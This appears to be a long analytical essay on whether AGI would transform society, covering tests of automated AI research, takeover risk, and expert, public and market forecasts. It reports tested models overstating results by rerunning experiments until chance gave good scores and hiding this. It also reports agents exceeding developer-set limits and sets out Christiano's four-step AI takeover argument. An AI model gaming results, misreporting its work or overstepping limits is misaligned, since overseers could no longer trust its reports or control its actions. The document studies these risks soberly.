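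Cunningham and colleagues also argue that fully automating AI research may not cause an intelligence explosion. In their models, good ideas can get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them. The mathematician I. J. Good, by contrast, wrote in 1965 that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines.

They add, more importantly for the implication claim, that AI might improve quickly at the narrow skills useful for AI research without improving much at the broad ones that other work requires. The loop could then run at full speed inside a few companies and have little effect outside them. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly expect products and their adoption to move at human speed even if AI improves itself rapidly. They also observe that AGI could exist long before or long after AI could improve itself in this way, so AGI would not by itself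 start the loop, which could also begin without AGI.

### Tests of automated researchers

Two recent tests suggest that present systems can't yet replace human AI researchers. In the first, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a new training method. It gave each model 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and compared the results with a recently published human method that neither model had seen. After Epoch adjusted for slower training, the best part of GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

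Both models also overstated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a good score, then played this down or left it out of their write-ups. People would therefore have to check everything such a system produced, which would cancel much of the benefit of automating the research. The human method was probably in the training data of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, but they still failed to match it. This suggests that carrying out ideas remains a problem, as well as finding them.

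The other test used open-ended questions, which have no score to maximise. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the agents' papers as if they were conference submissions and gave them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

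The agents did all the engineering without help, but their judgement was poor. They tested promising ideas on tiny or artificial datasets, gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, and finished with more than half their budget unspent. Other AI systems reviewed the drafts and pointed out many of the flaws that the human graders later found, but the agents responded mostly by adding caveats.

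This is a small study, and the graders knew that AI had written the papers. Kapoor and Narayanan, who both worked on it, had argued publicly that AI's impact will be gradual. But the papers seem to have been bad enough that a mild bias would not have changed the verdict, and repeating one question with a different model produced nearly all the same failures.

Neither test is strong evidence about AGI, which would by definition do research about as well as people do. The tests used models from the middle of 2026, and they show that the loop does not yet run without people. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback, thinks AI research could soon follow mathematics, where AI made an enormous number of advances in October. He grants that machine learning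 is messier and needs more computing power. This difference matters because a computer can check a proof without running an experiment.

### What a lead of a few months would be worth

Under Karnofsky's detailed definition, AI could be transformative through surveillance or autonomous weapons if these became the main driver of a change comparable to the Industrial Revolution. Chan and colleagues argue that this might happen because governments, companies and the branches of a state can restrain one another only while none of them can vastly outthink the others. A state with slightly better AI might turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace. Rivals who expected this might threaten or attack that state first, so the prospect of AGI could be destabilising even if AGI never delivered the advantage.

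Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea that the first country to build AGI would dominate the rest. Hundreds of thousands of people have the relevant skills, most of them in private companies, so no government could keep the methods secret for long. In 2025 they estimated that Chinese companies were at most 6 to 12 months behind American ones. They think even a lasting lead of a few months would matter less than how well a country uses AI, which depends on things like cloud computing and workforce training that take decades to build.

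Much of this dispute depends on whether AI progress accelerates. If progress became ten times faster, as in Chan and colleagues' calculation, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at today's pace. People who expect this acceleration and people who don't can therefore reasonably disagree about how much the same gap between countries matters.

Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence about adopting technology also comes mainly from whole economies. One agency can plan and launch a cyberattack without millions of firms having to reorganise. Their argument is stronger for weapons that a country has to manufacture in large numbers and train soldiers to use.

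The least certain step is the one from a temporary lead to lasting dominance. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, but this did not give it lasting control over the Soviet Union. AGI could differ by helping its owner stop rivals from catching up, for instance by sabotaging their computers. But a rival with nuclear weapons could still threaten to retaliate, and Chan and colleagues note that AI might strengthen defence more than attack in some areas.

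AGI might also change the balance of power inside countries. Rulers have always needed the cooperation of many soldiers, police officers and officials, who could refuse orders. Chan and colleagues warn that automating the work of the state would reduce how many people a ruler has to persuade. The reduction could be large for surveillance. In a country of 80 million people, spending an hour a day reading each person's messages would take about 10 million full-time staff. AI that could do this for one cent per person per day would cost about $290 million a year.

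Reading messages doesn't require AGI, so narrower systems may also make this route possible. It would count as transformative only if it brought lasting change to the way much of the world is governed. That depends at least as much on laws, elections and public resistance as on what AI can do.

### Who gives AI its power

In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) told an audience in Toronto on 9 November 2026 that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking for himself. By a takeover he means that AI systems pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. He thinks many people would probably die. Even if nobody did, a takeover would end human self-government,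 which would surely be as large a change as the industrial revolution.

His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers train AI by rewarding high scores, so they get systems that pursue high scores, sometimes by cheating or deceiving people.
2. Penalising the cheating sometimes teaches a system to cheat more cleverly, and no available fix is reliable.
3. Automated research could soon produce billions of systems that outperform the best people at almost everything.
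4. Such systems could come to treat people as obstacles, and would have the means to defeat them.

In tests during 2026, AI agents went beyond the limits their developers had set, but according to the account accompanying Christiano's lectures, they did not treat people as obstacles or aim to take over. The first step is therefore fairly secure, and the fourth is the weakest. A system that cheats to get a better score has some reason to avoid interference, but that is far from planning to overpower every government. The third step is also open to the doubts about whether AI can speed up its own improvement.

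Christiano says that no quantitative model exists and that any figure is a subjective opinion. He puts the chance of a takeover at about 50% if companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could, but hopes the real figure is much lower because they won't build it that way. In September he had estimated a 4% chance of a catastrophic loss of control within one year and 15% within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026).

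Narayanan and Kapoor think arguments like this confuse capability with power. They use "capability" to mean what a system can do when someone gives it a task, and "power" to mean the ability to change the world, which depends on what people let the system control. In Dario Amodei's description of "powerful AI", for example, they count proving unsolved theorems as a capability, but ordering materials and directing experiments as things people would have to allow. They argue that people can choose to keep AI as a supervised tool however capable it becomes. They expect businesses to make that choice because unsupervised AI would be bad for business, as it was for self-driving car companies, and they want regulators to reinforce it.

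The distinction is sound, so AGI would not be dangerous merely by existing. A system in a sealed laboratory with no one acting on its advice could do very little. The danger depends on whether people would keep all AGI systems under that kind of restriction, or under looser supervision that still worked.

One reason for doubt, given in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, is that intelligence has usually brought power. The most powerful people are not the cleverest, but they hire clever people. AI systems will have goals because users will give them some, and they could hire people and other AI systems. On this view, a capable system with a bank account and an internet connection could gain much of its power from people who never decided to give it power.

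Competition is a more practical reason. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* points out that the company that automates AI research first could gain a decisive advantage, so companies have strong incentives to take people out of the process. thezvi's *AI #179 Part 1* reports that more than 1,290 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter in 2026 warning that the companies were racing towards automated AI research faster than anyone could handle. According to BetaKit, Christiano thinks countries and companies take a risk if they don't use AI when their rivals do. Chan and colleagues add that people who stop doing the research lose the expertise they need to supervise it.

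Jones traces the underlying problem to incentives, since AI companies don't bear the full cost of the risks they create. Suppose a safety check costs $1 million a year and removes a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of a $10 billion disaster. The expected damage is $10 million a year, so the check is well worth its cost to society. But a company worth $500 million can't lose more than that, so its expected loss is only $500,000 a year, and skipping the check is profitable. Business incentives can work well for car crashes, which do little damage compared with the value of the company responsible, but fail for much larger disasters. Regulation could correct these incentives within a country, but competing countries would have to agree on it.

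Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore right that people decide how much power AI gets. But many people make that decision separately, and the cautious ones may lose out to less cautious ones, so a loss of control is possible but not inevitable. Even on Christiano's estimate of roughly even odds, AGI would not necessarily cause a takeover.

The three routes together make a transformation more likely than any one of them does, but how much more likely depends on how closely they are linked. If each had an independent 40% chance of leading to a transformation, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%. If all three depended on the same event, it would still be 40%. The routes are linked, because each becomes much more likely if AI improves quickly past human level.

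### Why harm could come before benefit

Weak links are a reason to expect the benefits of AGI to come slowly, but Jones argues that they may speed up the harm, because disrupting one essential task can stop everything. AI that was superhuman at programming might do little for growth on its own, since improving one task helps only a little, but someone could use it to attack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

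In the weak-link formula, disrupting a task can lower total output far more than expanding the task can raise it. In an economy of ten equally important tasks, with an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited output in one task raises total output by only 11%. Cutting one task's output by 90% lowers the total by 47%, and stopping the task altogether lowers it to zero. Real economies would recover part of the loss as people repaired the damage or found substitutes, but that would take time.

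Defenders would have AI too, which may be enough to protect them when attack and defense both happen on computers. Chan and colleagues think AI would help defenders less against biological threats. It could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to patients one at a time.

A disaster would also have to be enormous or permanent to count as transformative. Even the Black Death had no lasting effect on the long-run trends Muehlhauser studied, and an attack that closed the banks for a month would be far less severe. Human extinction, a permanent AI takeover or a lasting worldwide dictatorship would qualify.

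AGI could cause transformative harm decades before it brings transformative benefits. Faster growth requires machines that can do nearly all the essential tasks, but someone who wants to disrupt the economy needs only AI that is good enough to attack one of them. A summary of a talk by Jones and Tonetti, published by Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance (2026), suggests that if weak links delay explosive growth by 75 years, humanity may have time to deal with AI's existential risks. That holds only for risks that arrive along with the growth.

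## What experts, forecasters and markets expect

Many forecasts combine a judgment about whether AI will match people with one about what would follow if it did. Suppose one forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2045 and, if it does, a 20% chance of being transformative by then. Another gives it a 12.5% chance of arriving by 2045 and, if it does, an 80% chance of being transformative by then. Both put the chance of transformative AGI by 2045 at 10%, but they disagree sharply about how likely AGI is to be transformative if it arrives. To test whether AGI would necessarily be transformative, we need forecasts of AI's effects that take its abilities as given.

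### Forecasts for a world with very capable AI

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) collected forecasts of this kind between October 2025 and February 2026. The sample included 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI in companies or policy organisations, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of very accurate predictions, and 401 members of the American public. Respondents took eight hours on average, and most of the experts and forecasters explained their reasoning in writing.

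Karger and colleagues described three levels that AI might reach by 2030. At the "slow" level, AI can do half the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. At the "moderate" level, it can do almost all those that take five days. At the "rapid" level, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It outperforms every freelance programmer, paralegal and clerk, cuts years of research to months or days, and controls robots that can help in any home or factory. AI counts as having an ability only if it is as cheap and reliable as people are today.

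The rapid scenario goes further than AGI as usually defined, because it includes physical work and requires AI to be cost-competitive, but it falls slightly short in requiring AI to surpass people at most tasks, not roughly all. If experts believed that AGI would almost certainly be transformative, we would expect them to forecast enormous changes here. The table gives their median forecasts for the United States. Labour force participation is the share of adults who are working or looking for work, which was about 62% in early 2026.

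| Group | Growth, 2045–49, all things considered | Growth, 2045–49, rapid scenario | Participation in 2050, all things considered | Participation in 2050, rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

Economists expect rapid AI progress to add about one percentage point to growth. At that rate, matching the income gain of the industrial revolution would take more than three centuries. At the rate AI experts forecast, it would take about 160 years. Karger and colleagues attribute to AI roughly half of the fall in labour force participation that economists expect, or about 10 million jobs, and the rest to an ageing population and other trends.

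This is the most direct evidence from expert opinion against the implication claim, but it has two weaknesses. The forecasts stop at 2050, and the implication claim has no deadline. Also, economists most often explained their forecasts of modest growth by saying that technologies spread slowly, comparing AI with electricity, cars and personal computers. That is a good reason to expect little change by 2030, but a weaker one for 2050, twenty years after AI has become as cheap as people and better at most jobs.

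Karger and colleagues also suggest that respondents may have relied too heavily on past growth rates because the survey displayed them prominently. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on geopolitical questions that resolved within a few years, so their record is weak evidence of their skill at predicting the economy of 2050. The experts in the sample may not be typical either, since only 147 of the 4,866 contacted finished the survey.

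The forecasts also cover a wide range of outcomes around the medians. Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' forecasts for the rapid scenario and found about a one-in-seven chance that participation would be below 45% in 2050. At that level, tens of millions of people would have stopped working, which would be a much stronger candidate for a transformation than growth of 3.5%.

### What the public expects

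In August 2026, Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 American adults when AI would match a skilled professional at each of eight tasks, from writing routine business emails to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery. They asked about AI's use separately. About a quarter said AI could already build and maintain a software product. By 2030, 52% expected it to be able to run a small online business with no employees, and 39% expected it to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery. Another 40% said AI would never make one.

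The typical respondent expected AI to master six of the eight tasks by 2030, but expected people to use it for only 40% of the work it could do. They also expected AI to cut the time for a suitable task by about a third and to do the work alone about half the time.

Korinek and colleagues put each respondent's answers into their economic model, and the median result was growth of 5.3% a year by 2030. Respondents were not asked about growth, so this is the model's estimate rather than their own prediction. The figure covers only the 3,259 people who answered every question, which excludes anyone who was unsure about one.

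When Karger and colleagues asked members of the public directly, the median forecast was growth of 2.4% a year in the five years to 2030, and 3.5% in the rapid scenario. The two surveys had different samples and took place months apart, so their results aren't strictly comparable. But the difference suggests that people may expect a lot from AI without expecting the growth that those expectations imply in a standard model. Either they haven't thought through the consequences, or they expect obstacles that aren't in the model.

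### Why growth forecasts range from almost nothing to 30%

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists predictions of how much AI will add to annual growth. The lowest is Acemoglu's, at 0.07 percentage points. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, expects 0.15 points, and the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, expects about 2.5 points. Economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh estimate 18 points if machines take over all work within 20 years, and Epoch AI's GATE model gives 30 points.

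Leaders of AI companies and people close to them mostly predict high economic growth. According to Moll and Imas, Amodei has said that AI could push growth to about 10% to 15% a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has written that the coming decade could bring annual growth of 30% or more. The Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas advised people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s, and Elon Musk endorsed the advice. Moll and Imas interpret this as growth of 100% a year, though three doublings over the decade would need only about 23% a year.

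In *AI in 2040*, from Epoch AI's podcast, a speaker joked that economists would think a forecast of 10% growth by 2035 was insane, and that AI researchers would too, because it was so low.

As with the simulations, much of the spread in the forecasts comes from how much work they assume AI will do. Acemoglu assumes that AI will affect 4.6% of tasks within ten years, while Korinek and Suh assume that it will eventually do all of them. The gap between 18 points and the one extra point that economists expected in the rapid scenario is more informative, because both figures concern AI that can do most or all work. In Korinek and Suh's model, machines take over each task as soon as they can do it, whereas the surveyed economists expected slow adoption, shortages of energy and chips, and political resistance.

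Bias may also explain part of the spread. Moll and Imas suggest that AI insiders may extrapolate from their own surroundings, where AI has changed work quickly, or may believe what suits them. Economists are tempted to expect steady growth to continue, because growth in rich countries has been steady throughout their careers. A model's forecast may also differ from what its builders believe. Ege Erdil, lead author on Epoch's model, said he did not personally expect US growth to average 30% a year over the next ten years.

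### A forecast of less than 1%

In a 2023 paper for an Open Philanthropy contest on the future of AI, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders separated transformative AGI, which could do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less, from lesser achievements that people might also call AGI. For example, one system could surpass people at everything but cost $1,000 an hour to do an engineer's work. Another could write software for pennies but be unable to repair a pipe. They argued that either might exist by 2043 without transforming the economy.

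They then listed ten steps they thought were needed for transformative AGI by 2043, and estimated the chance of each, assuming all the earlier ones had succeeded.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| People invent algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% |
| People find a way for AGI to learn faster than humans do | 40% |
| The cost of running AGI falls below $25 an hour for the work of one person | 16% |
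| People invent cheap, good robots and produce them at scale | 60% |
| People massively expand the production of chips and power | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| Delays caused by AI itself do not derail it | 90% |
| Wars do not derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail it | 95% |

Multiplying the ten figures gives 0.4%. The software steps have a 24% chance of succeeding. If they do, the three steps for cost, robots, and chips and power have only about a 4% chance of all succeeding by 2043. So Allyn-Feuer and Sanders doubted that AGI-level software would arrive by 2043, and thought it even less likely that such software, if it did arrive, would be transformative by then.

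Multiplying is valid only if each probability takes full account of the earlier successes. Suppose that a project needs three steps, each with a 50% chance overall. If the steps are unrelated, the chance that all three succeed is 12.5%. Now suppose that AI progress is equally likely to be fast, which gives each step a 90% chance, or slow, which gives each a 10% chance. Each step still has a 50% chance overall, but the chance of all three is much higher:

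(0.9³ + 0.1³) ÷ 2 ≈ 36.5%

If one step succeeds, progress is probably fast, and the chance of the next step rises from 50% to 82%. After two successes, the chance of the last step is 89%. People easily forget to make such large adjustments, so long lists of steps tend to produce forecasts that are too low.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders meant each figure to be conditional on the earlier steps, so their method is sound. But some of the later figures look too low if those steps have succeeded. Companies with the software for AGI would expect enormous profits from cheaper computing and would invest accordingly, and AGI could help design the chips and robots. Raising the probability of the cost step to 50%, robots to 80%, and chips and power to 70% would raise the overall probability from 0.4% to about 2.5%.

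Events since 2023 also support higher probabilities for several steps. AI's recent results in mathematics and on unfamiliar games suggest that the software steps are more likely than they seemed, and the boom in data centres suggests the same about the steps involving chips and power. OpenAI's researchers use AI agents heavily, but this is weaker evidence about cost because their work covers far less than the full range of what a person can do. There is much less evidence of progress on robots.

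If we also raise the software steps to 90% and 80%, the total becomes about 7.6%. These replacements are rough guesses, but they show that the forecast depends on several debatable figures and that correcting any one of them would not make transformative AGI likely by 2043.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also assume that every step on their list is necessary. This fits their definition, which requires AI to do nearly all valuable work, but not Karnofsky's. AGI that cost $1,000 an hour and had no robots could still meet Karnofsky's definition if it discovered a world-changing technology. Wars and depressions might also delay AGI past 2043 without preventing it. So even if their estimate were exactly right, it would apply only to a demanding definition and a 2043 deadline, and would not show that AGI could never be transformative.

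### What interest rates suggest

Financial markets offer another way to find out what people expect. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that if investors expected transformative AI soon, real interest rates (interest rates minus inflation) would be high. People who expect to be much richer in the future have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow. People who expect AI to kill everyone also have little reason to save. In either case, borrowers would have to offer lenders a higher rate. A standard formula expresses this as:

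real interest rate ≈ impatience + γ × growth in consumption + yearly chance of catastrophe

Impatience is how much people prefer spending now to spending later, and γ measures how quickly an extra dollar becomes less valuable to people as they get richer. If impatience is 1%, γ is 1, growth is 2% and there is no risk of catastrophe, the real interest rate is about 3%. With 30% growth and the same other assumptions, it would be about 31%.

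When Chow and colleagues first made the argument in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely over the life of those loans or markets were badly wrong about it.

Rates have risen a lot since 2021. The real rate on 30-year US government bonds fell to a low of −0.44% in November 2021 and has averaged 1.14% over all available data, according to Multpl's *30 Year Real Interest Rate* (2026). At an auction on 20 August 2026, it was 2.973%, the highest since 2001, according to Tipswatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026). Tipswatch attributes most of the 2026 rise to an inflation shock. Data-centre construction may also have contributed, since companies are borrowing to pay for it, and that borrowing would raise rates whether or not AI turned out to be transformative.

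It is hard to say what probability of transformation a given rate implies. Suppose investors think that growth will either stay at 2% for 30 years or jump to 30% halfway through. Using the figures above, the 30-year rate would be:

| Chance that growth jumps to 30% | 30-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 20% | 3.7% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 100% | 17% |

Even a one-in-five chance of explosive growth raises interest rates by less than a percentage point. A bond's payment is worth little to people who have become extremely rich, so its price depends almost entirely on the future in which growth stays normal. Interest rates would therefore rise noticeably if investors were nearly certain of a transformation, but might barely change if they thought it only possible.

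The result also depends on what the rate would be without AI, which nobody knows, so any estimate is uncertain. If the normal rate is 3%, as in the table, the current rate suggests that investors give explosive growth almost no chance. If the normal rate is the historical average of 1.14% and AI explains the whole increase, they give explosive growth or catastrophe about a 40% chance within 30 years.

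Interest rates might not rise if people expected transformative AI. Workers who feared that AI would take their jobs might save more, which would lower rates. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages fall by about 85% once machines can do nearly everything. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that "economic growth" is "not really one thing". For example, if growth came mainly from new goods such as drugs that added decades to life, people might want more money in the future, not less.

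Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Pricing Transformative AI*, avoided the problem of the normal rate by measuring how bond yields (investors' returns on bonds) changed around the dates when leading companies released new AI models in 2023 and 2024. Yields on US government bonds fell by an average of more than 0.12 percentage points and were still lower 15 trading days later. In their economic model, this means that investors lowered their forecasts of growth, their estimates of the chance of an extreme outcome, or both. One explanation is that investors had expected more from the AI models.

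The study covers only 15 release events, and its statistical test assumes that companies chose release dates more or less at random. Andrews and Farboodi also show that expecting human extinction would affect bond prices in the same way as expecting unlimited wealth, since money would become useless in both cases. That matters little for the claim that AGI would necessarily be transformative, because either outcome would be transformative. A more serious problem is that bond prices don't show whether investors doubt that AGI will arrive or doubt that it will have large effects. An investor who was sure that AGI would arrive in 2030 and have modest effects would accept the same low rate as one who thought AGI was impossible.

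### Whether experts disagree about AI or about its effects

Cunningham concluded from the forecasts he collected that the disagreement about growth "is about the AI, not about the economics". If he is right, people mostly disagree about how capable AI will become and would largely agree about what AGI would do.

Karger and colleagues found the opposite among the experts they surveyed. Disagreement about the effects of AI at a given level of ability accounted for 16.1% of the variation in economists' forecasts of growth in 2030, while disagreement about which level AI would reach accounted for only 0.3%. Nearly all the rest came from each economist's own uncertainty.

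The 0.3% is small partly because the economists expected AI's abilities to make little difference to growth. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario a chance of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. If rapid progress adds one percentage point to growth, raising its probability from 6.7% to 20% adds only 0.13 points to expected growth. If rapid progress added 15 points, the same change in probability would add 2 points. So the survey shows that beliefs about abilities matter little to the forecasts of people who expect modest effects, but it doesn't show this for people who expect large effects, such as Amodei and Aschenbrenner.

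Karger and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have imagined different levels of AI within the same scenario, and that their sample may have missed people with the most extreme beliefs about AI's abilities. Cunningham and Karger's team may each be right about the people they studied. Economists disagree with one another mostly about AI's effects, but they seem to disagree with AI company leaders about its abilities as well.

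Expert forecasts of AI's abilities have already proved too cautious in one important case. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a repeated survey of the same experts, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. AI has now solved two of these seven famous mathematical problems, the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem. If the chance had been the same every year, the forecast would have implied only about a 6% chance within the first year.

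This mistake doesn't show that experts also underestimate AI's effects. In February 2026, the same panel gave the rapid scenario a higher probability than Karger and colleagues' respondents had, but its economic forecasts were almost the same. Experts seem to have raised their expectations of AI's abilities without expecting much more growth, which suggests that evidence of greater abilities may not settle the dispute about effects.

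Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that the dispute over whether AGI would transform society is mostly philosophical rather than technical. They divide experts into "transformationalists" and "skeptics". Weak transformationalists, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, consider a transformation likely if current trends continue and superintelligence proves feasible. Strong transformationalists consider it inevitable. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, for example, accepts that progress in each technology eventually levels off, but argues that new technologies replace old ones, so overall progress stays exponential. Fisher and Severini trace this kind of reasoning to the historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 extrapolated from the growth of coal mining and later predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025.

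Fisher and Severini identify three questions that divide the camps: whether intelligence needs a biological body, how far ahead people can sensibly predict, and whether technological progress follows a long-run pattern. They are right that knowing how today's models work doesn't settle them. But much of the dispute concerns things that people will be able to measure, such as how quickly firms adopt AI that can do their work, so calling it philosophical makes it sound harder to resolve than it is.

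The strong claim, that AGI would *necessarily* be transformative, gets little support in Karger and colleagues' survey, even from people who work on AI. If AI progressed rapidly, the AI experts' typical range for annual economic growth in the late 2040s was 2.3% to 9.3%, with a one-in-ten chance of growth below that range and the same chance of growth above it. Growth near the bottom of the range would be similar to today's.
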